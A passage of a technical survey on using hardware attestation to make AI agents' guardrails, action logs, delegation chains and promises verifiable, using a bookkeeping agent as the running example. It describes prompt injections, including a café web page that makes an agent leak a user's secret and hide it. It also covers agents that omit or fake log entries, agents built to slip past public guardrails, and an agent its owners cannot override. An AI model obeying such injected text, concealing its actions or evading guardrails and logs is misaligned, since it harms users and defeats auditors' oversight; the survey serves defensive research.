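*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a related case in which a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them, but applicants want evidence that it followed its declared procedure. For each proposal, the TEE signs a record containing hashes of the original file and a cleaned version, the measurement of the model and rules, the time, and the model's output. A human panel makes the final decision.

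The cleaning step guards against instructions that applicants can hide in white text, file metadata, comments or characters that look like ordinary letters. A program removes everything a reader would not see, searches for phrases such as "assign maximum score", and lists its findings in a report attached to the record. Bicakci accepts that no fixed set of rules will catch every trick.

The design is weak here because the cleaning takes place outside the TEE. An agency employee could delete a strong paragraph from a proposal and record it as cleaning. An auditor can detect this by running the published cleaning program on the original file and comparing hashes, if the program always gives the same output for the same file. Moving the program into the TEE would be simpler. The design is also untested, since Bicakci describes no prototype.

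Cleaning is harder for source code. A program can strip comments, but names and text strings remain, and some of them affect how the code runs. A better safeguard is to measure how often the examining model fails. An auditor could plant flaws in a few hundred programs, run the examining model on them in a TEE, and publish the share it missed. The firm could then use that miss rate to judge how far to trust a verdict, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

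### What each result entitles the firm to believe

| Signed result | What the firm may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching launch measurement | The machine loaded this program with these settings | What the agent will do with any given input |
| Test score from Attestable Audits | The model with this hash got this score on this test | Whether the test is relevant, and what happens on inputs chosen by an attacker |
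| Property card from Laminator | This model came from these data, or has this accuracy or fairness value on them | Whether the data and the measure are suitable |
| Session record from PAL\*M | This model wrote this reply after this conversation | Whether the reply is true or the action wise |
| Verdict on secret code | This examining model gave this answer about this program | Whether the answer is right |
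| Record from Bicakci's design | This model and these rules gave this score to the cleaned proposal | Whether the score is fair and the cleaning honest |

All these conclusions also depend on the hardware working as its maker promises, and each applies to only one hash. A score for the whole agent therefore expires with each new release, but a score for the model alone stays valid while its weights and settings are unchanged. An agent with weekly releases needs a weekly test, which the developer can automate in each build. The firm can then set its verifier to reject any measurement that lacks a signed result for the test the firm requires.

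## Proving which checks ran and what the agent did

A launch measurement, or a test score tied to a model's hash, describes the agent before it starts work. When the agent pays an invoice three weeks later, the bookkeeping firm wants to know whether the payment check ran on that invoice and where the money went. The firm therefore needs new evidence for each reply and action.

### Signed evidence for each reply

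Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a way to produce such evidence for a guardrail, which is software that inspects an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls and blocks those that break a rule. Developers often advertise a guardrail but keep the agent itself secret, so users cannot tell whether the guardrail runs. The system works in four steps:

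1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings in an open-source wrapper program. The wrapper starts in a TEE, which measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the running wrapper. The measurement does not cover the agent, but all the agent's messages and tool calls pass through the wrapper.
3. For each reply, the wrapper requests new evidence from the TEE and puts this value in the field for extra data:

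   d = H(input, reply)

4. The user calculates the same hash from the message they sent and the reply they received. They also compare the measurement with that of the published wrapper.

The TEE signs the wrapper's hash but does not monitor the guardrail while it runs. Anyone who reads the wrapper's source code can confirm that every reply must pass the guardrail first. The formula contains no nonce, so a careful user would add one to each message.

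Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents in an AWS Nitro Enclave, with GPT-5.1 as the model. They connected one agent to Telegram, where other users could ask it for evidence. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Loki picks out factual claims in a reply and checks them by searching the web.

To test the verification, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, one byte of the evidence in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time. Changing the code gave the wrong measurement, changing the evidence gave an invalid signature, and changing the reply gave the wrong hash.

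Running in the enclave made replies and guardrail checks 25 to 38% slower. In the worst case, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the evidence added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave has to keep the whole runtime in memory, so it needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small server without a TEE. Over a 30-day month, that comes to about $138 instead of $7.50. The difference would be smaller for a firm whose agent already needs a larger server.

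### Why a guardrail that ran may not have helped

On a set of real chat messages, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe ones (its recall), and 59% of the messages it flagged were in fact unsafe (its precision). The F1 score combines the two figures:

2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56,

where a perfect guardrail would score 1. A user can therefore hold valid evidence for a reply to one of the 46% of unsafe messages that the guardrail missed.

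Jin and colleagues warn that their method "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", both because of ordinary errors and because a malicious developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent whose harmful replies get past it. A financial news agent, for example, could give false advice with valid evidence attached. If the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might also switch the guardrail off. To prevent this, they suggest loading only text such as prompts, which rules out agents that bring their own code.

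Another gap in the prototype is that Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, on a service that the wrapper called over the internet. The evidence shows that the wrapper is programmed to call the service and act on its response, but not that Llama Guard produced the response. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

### What an action record contains

To know what the agent did over a month, the firm needs a record of every action, because evidence for a single reply covers only that reply. Sokolov calls such a record an action evidence package. Each entry gives the action, who or what authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. For the bookkeeping agent, an entry might record a payment of €1,840 to an approved supplier under the firm's standing rule, with the hash of the invoice and the bank's reference number. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*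 (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format that also covers messages, the model's written reasoning and system events.

The runtime signs the entries and usually chains their hashes the way processors chain measurements. If someone later changes €1,840 to €840, that entry's hash and all later ones change. The firm can detect the edit if it has kept a recent hash. If nobody outside the hosting company has one, the company can rewrite the whole chain and sign it again.

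Even an unaltered chain contains only what the agent's own software reported, so the software being checked supplies the evidence. Sokolov therefore puts the verifier's nonce and the hash of the outcome into signed hardware evidence. In his test on an emulated TPM, the verifier rejected a false outcome attached to genuine evidence. The verifier reports separately whether someone authorised the action and whether the machine was in the promised state. A payment can look properly authorised in the record but fail the second check, which would mean that different software wrote the record.

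TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to make such records a common standard. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique as saying that no single company should define what counts as proof.

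PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for a payments agent. It is a single EAT that contains:

- the model's name and the hash of its weights
- the runtime's measurement
- the hash of the policy, and whether the software enforces it
- a label for the data, here "confidential"
- the hash of the list of tool calls, and their number, here 3
- the verifier's result, and a link to a transparency log

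Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in ten weeks, which shows interest but doesn't measure security. OPAQUE's announcement gives no results on speed or resistance to attack. TRACE stores only a hash of the tool calls, so the firm would need the full list to find out whom the agent paid. Kainan and Hershman (2026) write in *Agentic process evidence* that version 0.2, still a draft, does not link a record to what the session produced, such as a particular change to a program.

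### Actions missing from the record

Suppose the bookkeeping agent makes three approved payments and one unapproved payment, and its software leaves the unapproved one out of the log. The log still has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, and it is identical to the log of an honest agent that made only the three approved payments. An auditor who reads only this log cannot tell the two cases apart, and so cannot confirm that every payment had approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that if the audited party writes all the records, no signature or hash chain can show that they are complete.

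In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and altered the software to write false entries. The altered software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

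Omissions also happen without bad intent. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, replies were missing from the record in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal such changes. One language model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records, but also 42% of genuine ones. Human readers flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of genuine ones. Dai and colleagues then compared the records with a second log, which their test environment kept outside the agent's software. This method found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 genuine records.

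The bookkeeping firm's bank statement is already a second log of payments. The firm should compare it with the agent's record in both directions, because a payment missing from the agent's record is as worrying as a recorded payment that the bank never made. But the bank statement doesn't show whether the agent's software copied invoices to another server. To detect such copying, the firm can use a measured program that controls the agent's network connection and records everything that leaves. Once someone has reviewed its code, this program can serve as the second writer.

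Several designs try to make omissions impossible or at least visible:

- *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires the system to store the record before it carries out the action. A crash can then leave a record without an action, but not an action without a record.
- *HANSARD* (2026) places recorders, with signing keys in a TEE, wherever an agent calls a model or tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. They number their entries, so a reader who finds 41, 42 and 44 knows that one is missing. This works only for actions that pass through a recorder.
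- Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, has the component that holds the agent's keys write the record. It sends the latest hash of the chain with each request, so every outside service that the agent uses keeps a copy. It also sends a regular signed signal, and an interruption shows that someone stopped it. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

### Recording a disclosure before it happens

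The most complete tested answer to omission comes from Shiina and colleagues. Their system, CORDE, keeps a user's data inside the TEE unless the software first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why. The record goes to a ledger in a separate TEE. For the bookkeeping firm, the process would be as follows:

1. The firm's software checks the evidence of the agent's TEE, which also identifies the ledger that the agent uses.
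2. Before the agent sends an invoice number to a supplier's website, its runtime submits the content, the recipient and the reason to the ledger.
3. The ledger stores the record, gives it the next number in the firm's own series, and confirms. Only then does the runtime send the data.
4. When the firm asks for its records, it includes a nonce. The ledger signs the nonce and the latest number. If that number is 412 and record 207 is missing, the firm knows that the list is incomplete.

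The first step prevents a split view, in which the provider records disclosures in one ledger and shows the firm another. Both ledgers would pass attestation because both run the same approved software.

In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address and not mention it. The agent followed the instruction and answered with only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could discover it from the ledger, which contained the outgoing request with the secret in it.

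Each record delayed a tool call by about 43 milliseconds, and a ledger of three machines could store about 880 records a second. Shiina and colleagues assume that the hardware is secure, that someone has reviewed the software, and that the provider avoids any cheating that users could notice. A provider could, for example, record a disclosure in encrypted form that only it can read, but the suspicious entry would stay in the ledger. If the provider destroys the ledger, users get an error message but may be unable to tell whether the loss was accidental.

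### Proving what an outside service answered

The runtime may record that a supplier's website listed a certain bank account, but the firm wants evidence that the website sent that page. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), which Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) describe in *VET Your Agent*, attaches a proof to each such exchange. A public identity document for the agent lists its model and tools and how to check each one. Grigor and colleagues tested two kinds of proof.

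A TEE proxy is a measured program in a TEE that passes the request to the website and signs the exchange. This is fast, but the proxy handles the unencrypted text, including any password, so confidentiality depends on the TEE.

With a Web Proof, the agent's host and an independent notary jointly run the encrypted connection, and neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the messages, so the notary never sees the password. The notary signs a commitment to the messages, which works like a sealed copy, and the host can later reveal selected parts and prove that they match. The proof can't be trusted if someone steals the notary's signing key.

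Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that gets public market prices through a TEE proxy and uses Web Proofs for Claude Haiku 4.5's trading decisions, because those requests contain secrets. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof and 4.2 seconds with a proxy, a difference that matters little to an agent that trades occasionally.

A valid proof can still cover a false answer, for example if a fraudster has changed the supplier's website. The host can also hold back answers or present old ones. A dishonest host could ask the model ten times whether to pay an invoice, get nine refusals, and submit only the one approval, along with its valid proof. To prevent this, measured code would have to make the calls itself and number them.

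### Monitoring the agent from the operating system

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which checks an agent's behaviour while it runs on a shared supercomputer. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records which files the agent opens, how much data it reads and writes, which servers it contacts and which programs it starts. Every second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with a list of permitted behaviour. The verifier can have the agent slowed down, suspended or stopped, and logs its decisions in a hash chain.

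The attacks in the test either hid instructions in a shared data file, a shared temporary folder or a compromised tool, or used two agents together to smuggle data out. The median amount of data that escaped before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is little for a research dataset but more than enough for a bank password.

Attestation in AEGIS is weaker than in TEEs, because software controlled by the supercomputer's operator signs the evidence. AEGIS protects the operator from a hijacked agent, whereas the bookkeeping firm wants protection from the operator. To protect the firm, the monitor would have to run inside the confidential virtual machine, as part of the measured system. It would also need a precise list of permitted behaviour, because a payment to a fraudster goes to the same bank server as a payment to a supplier and the monitor would otherwise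 not detect it.

The six designs have gone through very different amounts of testing:

| Design | Who produces the evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A measured wrapper in a Nitro Enclave | 210 alterations to code, evidence or replies | Detected all; 25–38% slower |
| Action evidence packages | The agent's runtime, with evidence from a TPM | Four cases on an emulated TPM | Correct verdict in all four |
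| TRACE | The agent's runtime in a TEE | None in OPAQUE's announcement | None |
| VET | A TEE proxy or a notary | Five models; up to 32 rounds of conversation with the notary | Proxy: up to 18% slower. Notary: 16–77% slower at first, and 1.9 to 7.9 times the usual delay by round 32 |
| AEGIS | A monitor that the operator controls | Four attacks, three times each; 42 harmless actions | Detected all attacks, typically in half a second; no false alarms; under 0.055% of processor time for the verifier |
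| CORDE | A ledger in a separate TEE | 723 tasks with frequent tool calls, on an H100 | 0.44% slower; all 13,402 outgoing requests matched a record |

### Which parts of a record the hardware supports

One signature can cover a record whose parts come from sources of very different reliability. The sample TRACE record, for example, includes a hash of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an agent calls that model over the internet, the TEE never loads the weights, so the hash is only a claim that someone gave to the runtime. It still appears in the same signed file as the runtime's measurement. Ganesan handles a similar problem by labelling actions that need no credential, such as local file edits, as "runtime-reported".

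The firm can sort the entries for one payment in the same way:

| Entry in the record | Basis for believing it |
|---|---|
| The runtime has measurement 5d20…e9 | The processor measured the software and signed the result |
| The payment check ran and passed | Measured code wrote the entry, and a reviewer can confirm from the source code when it does so |
| The runtime sent the bank an order for €1,840 | Measured code wrote the entry, and the bank statement can confirm it |
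| A certain outside model recommended the payment | The provider's server sent the reply, but only the provider knows which model wrote it |
| The supplier's website lists this account | A Web Proof or TEE proxy can show that the website sent the page, but not that the page is correct |
| The owner approved the payment | A signature made with the owner's key is strong evidence, but a click logged by the agent's own interface is weak |
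| The invoice is for office furniture | The model read this in the invoice, and nobody else checked it |

In Zhao's example of the difference between the two kinds of approval, a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. The agent's chat window logs a confirmation for one such email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy.

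## Attestation between agents and along chains of delegation

An agent can also hire other agents. Suppose the bookkeeping agent, A, hires a tax agent, B, to prepare the firm's quarterly return, and B hires a translation agent, C, to translate the foreign invoices. A different company runs each of them. The firm has checked A, but its invoices now also reach B and C.

### Two agents checking each other

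Before A sends any invoices, it needs to know that B runs the published tax program. B has a reason to check A too, because it will file a return based on A's figures and does not want them from a program that invents expenses. In mutual attestation, each agent is both attester and relying party:

1. A and B open an encrypted connection, and each sends the other a new nonce.
2. Each gets evidence from its own processor, containing the other's nonce and a value tied to the connection.
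3. Each checks the other's evidence in the same way that the firm checked A.
4. Neither sends data or money until both checks have passed.

If A runs on an AMD chip and B on an Intel chip, A's verifier must accept Intel's root key and read Intel's format, and B's verifier must do the same for AMD. The invoices are only as safe as the weaker chip, since both agents hold a copy.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes CrossGuard, a design for this situation. CrossGuard lets TEEs on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP check each other without shared trust infrastructure, and stores the attestation records on a blockchain, a ledger maintained jointly by many computers. Each agent would still have to accept the other chip maker's root key. The paper reports no test results for CrossGuard, and notes that the journal that published the design is unrelated to an older Elsevier journal of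 the same name.

Evidence also reveals which software and firmware an agent runs, and this information might be useful to a competitor or attacker. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Tian and colleagues that would let agents of different organisations check each other without revealing sensitive operational data to one another or to a central verifier.

An agent's verifier is part of its runtime, so the agent's measurement covers it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) counts the relying party's verifier as part of the trusted computing base, because the guarantee fails if the verifier makes a mistake. For the firm, this means a reviewer of A's source code should also look at how A decides which tax agents to accept.

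### Why A's check of B does not cover C

B's evidence describes what B's virtual machine loaded. C runs on another machine, so B's evidence would be the same whether C was an approved translator in a TEE or a program that sold invoices to competitors. Forough and colleagues point out that in attestation one verifier normally checks one TEE, and that no TEE architecture natively supports passing trust along a chain.

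A could rely on B to check C. B's measured code might send invoices only to translators with certain measurements, and only after checking their evidence. A reviewer can read that rule in B's source code, and A's check of B then confirms that B is running that code. But A is relying on B's choice of translators. If B keeps the list of approved translators in an unmeasured settings file, B's operator can add any program to it.

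Alternatively, A could check C itself. B would have to pass on:

- C's evidence and certificate chain
- a pointer to the source code and reference value for C's program
- the permission that B gave C, such as reading this quarter's foreign invoices
- C's translation, together with a hash of the task, signed with the key in C's evidence

Without C's signature, B could show A evidence from a genuine translator and have another program do the work. Even with the signature, A learns only that C took part. B could also have sent the same invoices to a fourth agent, and no evidence from C would reveal it. Only B's own code can rule that out, so A needs to know what B's code allows even if A checks C directly. B may also refuse to name its subcontractors for business reasons, and then A can only rely on B's check of them.

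### Freshness and the number of checks

A's nonce has to reach C, or B could pass on old evidence. Suppose A sends B the nonce n. B can send C the value

H(n ‖ task),

and C's processor includes it in the evidence. A can calculate the same value and confirm that C's processor signed after A sent n. The drawback is that C has to produce new evidence for every customer's task.

The delays add up. On the TDX figures that Markus Rudy measured, opening a connection and checking the evidence takes about 1.36 seconds. If the firm checks A, A then checks B, and B then checks C, the three checks take

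3 × 1.36 ≈ 4.1 seconds

before C translates a word. Short-lived tokens save time but make the information older. If B accepted C on a token that was five minutes old, and A accepts B's statement about this five minutes later, A is relying on C's state ten minutes ago. If the chip maker has revoked C's certificate in the meantime, A finds out only if B checks again and passes on the news.

The number of checks depends on who checks whom. In a chain of n agents, it takes n − 1 checks if each agent checks only the next one, and n(n − 1)/2 if each checks every agent below it. For ten agents, that is 9 or 45. In a network where any two agents may deal with each other, and both sides check, the number is

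n(n − 1).

If each of a thousand agents checked every other, they would need 999,000 checks, or about 96 million a day if the checks were repeated every 15 minutes. This is an upper limit, because most agents deal with only a few others. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody has established how much overhead verification adds for large fleets of agents. A shared verifier that issues tokens would reduce the work to one full appraisal per agent in each period, but all thousand agents would then depend on that verifier.

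### One report for several agents

If the agents run on one machine, a single attestation report can cover them all. Omega, the research platform that protects both runtime and model, does this with a component called the Trusted Agent Platform. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes how Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to isolate them from the software that supervises them.

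When a user first connects, the platform provides evidence containing the user's nonce, the hash of the GPU's evidence and the hash of a new public key. It then measures each agent's code, model and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model), and stores these measurements in protected memory. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and gives the user one report for the whole job.

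Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, for a total of 25.5 seconds. Attesting the input and output of a request added only about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks mathematical models of protocols, to prove that a user who accepts a report has a result from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

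Omega's prototype runs on AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100, but the tests did not include the privilege levels or the measured start-up process. The results therefore measure Omega's speed, not whether its isolation withstands a malicious agent. The tests did cover Omega's policies, which limit the tools an agent may call and the data it may pass to them. Attacks in five categories succeeded 90 to 100% of the time without the policies and never with them, though blocking one category depended on asking a person to confirm the action.

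Omega would solve the firm's problem if all three companies ran their agents in the same virtual machine. If C runs elsewhere, Omega can control whether B contacts C, but its report does not include a measurement of C's code. Forough and colleagues conclude that Omega does not fully solve the problems of ensuring freshness and tracing where results came from in long chains.

### Responsibility, code and permission

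Before dealing with an unfamiliar agent, a relying party needs to know who is responsible for it, what code it runs and what it is allowed to do. Attestation shows only what code the agent runs. B's evidence does not identify a company that the firm can sue over a faulty tax return, or show the tax office that the firm authorised B to file returns.

Many organisations cannot establish who is responsible even for their own agents' actions. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, the service they contact cannot identify which of them acted.

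On 17 June 2026, the advisory board of Estonia's national AI programme agreed that the country would create "AI ID codes" for agents, according to Global Government Forum's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (2026). The codes should let the government trace what an agent does for a person or organisation, and let people give an agent limited rights instead of access to everything. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said people need to know whom an agent represents, what rights it has and who answers for its actions.

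The plan, as Global Government Forum describes it, includes no check of the agent's software, so a hosting company could replace the program behind a valid ID code. Attestation could fill this gap if the identity record and the attestation evidence contained the same public key. The Estonian tax office could then confirm that the agent belongs to the firm, may file returns and runs the approved program.

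Permissions should shrink along a chain, a principle called scope attenuation. The firm might let A read all its invoices and pay approved suppliers. A might let B read one quarter's invoices and file a return, and B might let C read only the foreign invoices. If C then tried to file a return, the tax office should refuse. Otsuka and colleagues explain that this is difficult in practice because no widely used token format carries a verifiable chain of permissions, and services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions.

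A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, covers part of this. In version 1.0.0, an agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation, and the request travels along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification deliberately leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

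### Designs based on certificates and ledgers

AttestMCP and BlockA2A appear alongside TEE designs in the survey by Forough and colleagues, but they mainly deal with identity and permission.

AttestMCP extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found that a tool server can claim any capability without proof, send text to the model that appears to come from the user, and influence through its output what the agent does with other servers. AttestMCP requires each server to have a certificate listing its capabilities, issued by a platform company such as Anthropic. It also authenticates every message, labels text from servers, and prompts the user before data passes from one server to another.

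Forough and colleagues describe AttestMCP as backed by TEEs, but a developer gets a certificate by proving control of a web domain or a software registry account, and nobody measures the server's code. A server with a valid certificate could therefore run altered software.

Maloyan and Namiot built AttestMCP as an add-on to the agent's side of the connection and tested it in 847 attack scenarios, using three models from 2024. The share of successful attacks fell from 52.8% to 12.4% overall, and from 61.3% to 8.7% for attacks that spread from one server to another. The 8.7% figure warrants caution because it is identical to their result for blocking all data flow between servers, a setting in which agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks. In a separate test of AttestMCP's default setting, which is to ask the user, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of tasks.

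*BlockA2A* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a decentralised identifier, which its holder controls with a key instead of through a central registry. A blockchain keeps the audit record, and smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) control access. Forough and colleagues say the design combines this ledger with TEE attestation, but the BlockA2A team's own summary in *InterSAGE* (2026) mentions only the identifiers, the ledger and the contracts.

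The same summary reports that BlockA2A defended against various attacks and worked with A2A. The team nevertheless removed the blockchain from BlockA2A's successor, InterSAGE, so that the system could also run on small devices and on networks cut off from the internet. *AIP* (2026) also objects that blockchain-based identifiers take time to look up, and that a verifier still needs an outside reason to trust a self-certified key, which brings back a central authority.

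| Design | What it can establish | What has been built and tested |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Platform | The code and models of agents in one virtual machine, and the limits on their actions | Prototype with working attestation and policies, tested without its hardware isolation between privilege levels |
| CrossGuard | The code of agents on Intel and AMD chips | Otsuka and colleagues describe a specification but no tests |
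| AttestMCP | Who published a tool server and what it may do | Add-on tested in 847 attack scenarios; no formal proof |
| BlockA2A | Who an agent is, what it may do and what it did | Tests of attacks and of use with A2A, according to *InterSAGE* |

Forough and colleagues know of no complete method for checking a chain of several agents. Until one exists, the firm should keep its chains short. It could have A hire only agents whose measured code either does not subcontract or checks every subcontractor against a list the firm has approved.

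### Promises that the owner cannot break

Attestation can also make an agent's promises more believable by showing that the firm it works for cannot override them. Suppose the firm orders custom-made desks and pays a deposit into an account that A controls. A promises the supplier that it will not return the deposit to the firm unless the supplier agrees. Normally the supplier would have little reason to believe this, because the firm could log in and take the money back. But the firm cannot do that if A created the account's key inside its TEE and A's measured code never releases the key.

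Nous Research, working with members of Teleport and Flashbots, tried this with an AI agent called TEE_HEE that posted on X, formerly Twitter. The developers wanted to prove that no person was posting in the agent's name. They could not do this by promising to forget the password, so they had software in an Intel TDX virtual machine take over the account:

1. The developers gave the software the password of an email account. The software checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one that it had created inside the TEE.
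2. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email account. It then removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, all of which could have given the developers a way back in.
3. It obtained an access token, with which the agent posted every 30 minutes.

Immediately after changing the password, the software requested evidence with the X account's name in the extra-data field. Anyone could compare the measurement with the published code and see that the program produces such evidence only after it takes over the account.

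The evidence shows that the developers could not log in to the account, but not that a particular model wrote the posts. This is because the model ran outside the TEE and the agent reached it through OpenRouter, a routing service that Nous Research had to trust. X controls its servers and could have suspended the account or changed its contents.

An owner who cannot override an agent may also be unable to correct it. If A's code has a bug that sends deposits to the wrong supplier, the firm cannot take the key away from A. The firm can ask the hosting company to switch the machine off, but if the only copy of the key is in protected memory, the money is lost. An agent that copied its keys to TEEs on many machines would be even harder to stop. Nous Research points out that TEE_HEE ran on a single machine and that its developers could cut the power.

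The developer can address this by writing a recovery path into the measured code, where everyone who relies on the agent can read it. TEE_HEE's code released the account's credentials to its developers seven days after launch, so followers could know in advance that the guarantee would last only a week. A badly designed recovery path can be exploited. For example, if the timer depends on a clock that the operator can change, the operator can trigger the release early.

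A recovery path weakens the promise to the extent that it gives control back to the owner, so the developer should give back only the control needed to correct the agent. For the deposit, A's code could let the firm stop all payments at any time, but require signatures from both the firm and the supplier to move the money or install new code. The firm could then halt a faulty agent without being able to take the deposit. The supplier would still need the firm's cooperation to get paid, because a TEE can prevent A from making a forbidden payment but cannot force anyone to keep A running.

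## Attacks on the hardware and how to respond to them

All the checks so far assume that the processor protects the TEE's memory and signs only true reports. Researchers have shown many times that both assumptions can fail. Some attacks need control of other software on the same machine, some need physical access to it, and some would need the chip maker's signing keys. The bookkeeping firm can therefore ask which of these its hosting company has. The company controls the software on its servers, may or may not have physical access to them, and almost certainly does not have Intel's or AMD's keys.

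### Attacks from software on the same machine

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from a malicious host, so chip makers usually fix attacks that a host can carry out with software alone. The best-known early examples, Foreshadow (2018) and Plundervolt (2019), affected Intel SGX. Foreshadow let other software on the machine read protected memory, and Plundervolt caused calculation errors that revealed secret keys. Both could be patched, but Gloria Z points out that giving up some of the chip features behind such attacks would make processors slower.

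Several serious software attacks published in 2026 affect AMD SEV-SNP. One of them, Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, can forge SEV-SNP reports. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that the attack also lets the host read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory. The host can also run the machine in debug mode without SEV-SNP detecting it, so the firm's check that debug mode is off would still pass. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeds every time.

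*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that a different flaw gives the same access on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. AMD accepted that the flaw was in scope and issued an advisory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack on AMD's security processor, the small separate processor that signs the evidence. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a host can interfere with a running confidential virtual machine if the processor has simultaneous multithreading turned on, which lets one core run two streams of instructions at once.

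These results do not show that Intel's chips are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent of the check that Fabricked defeats, but it is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more about its design, which makes its mistakes easier to find. However, Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX or Arm CCA, because neither relies on a separate security processor.

Side-channel attacks infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. TDXRay traces which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, and PowerHooK recovers parts of encryption keys from AMD machines by measuring power. AMD's response to TDXRay places such tracing outside SEV-SNP's guarantees and advises developers to write code whose behaviour does not depend on secret data. AMD described PowerHooK as another way to exploit known weaknesses.

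### A stolen seed that updates cannot repair

A firmware update normally restores trust in an AMD chip, because the chip's signing key changes with the firmware version. Each chip contains a secret root seed. In simplified form, the chip starts with the root seed as s(255) and calculates a value for each lower version by the rule

s(v − 1) = H(s(v)).

Firmware version 22 receives only s(22). Someone who breaks that version can calculate s(21) but cannot reverse the hash to get s(27), so the outdated server in the firm's second attempt could not pass as running version 27.

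Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from an EPYC 7413, a third-generation AMD server processor code-named Milan. Their attack used only software and required the ability to replace the machine's firmware, which a hosting company has. Anyone with the root seed can calculate the signing key for every firmware version and forge a report that claims version 27. Updating the firmware afterwards does not help, because the seed stays the same.

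AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But a dishonest operator can reinstall the old firmware, so the firm should reject Milan processors altogether unless it trusts the operator. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their evidence does not justify rejecting later generations.

### Attacks that need physical access

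Physical attacks have become cheap. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the equipment for the BadRAM attack cost less than $10, and the researchers could fake AMD's attestation reports and insert backdoors into protected virtual machines. Tyson's *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs using a Raspberry Pi Pico* notes that Intel SGX and Arm CCA already had countermeasures. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware fixes and recommends memory modules with locked settings. The new firmware checks for the problem at start-up, and the attestation evidence shows whether it has completed the check, according to Asad, McClurg and Woodhead's *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

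Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. The second-hand equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026), whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

| Attack | Chips | What the researchers obtained | Maker's answer |
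|---|---|---|---|
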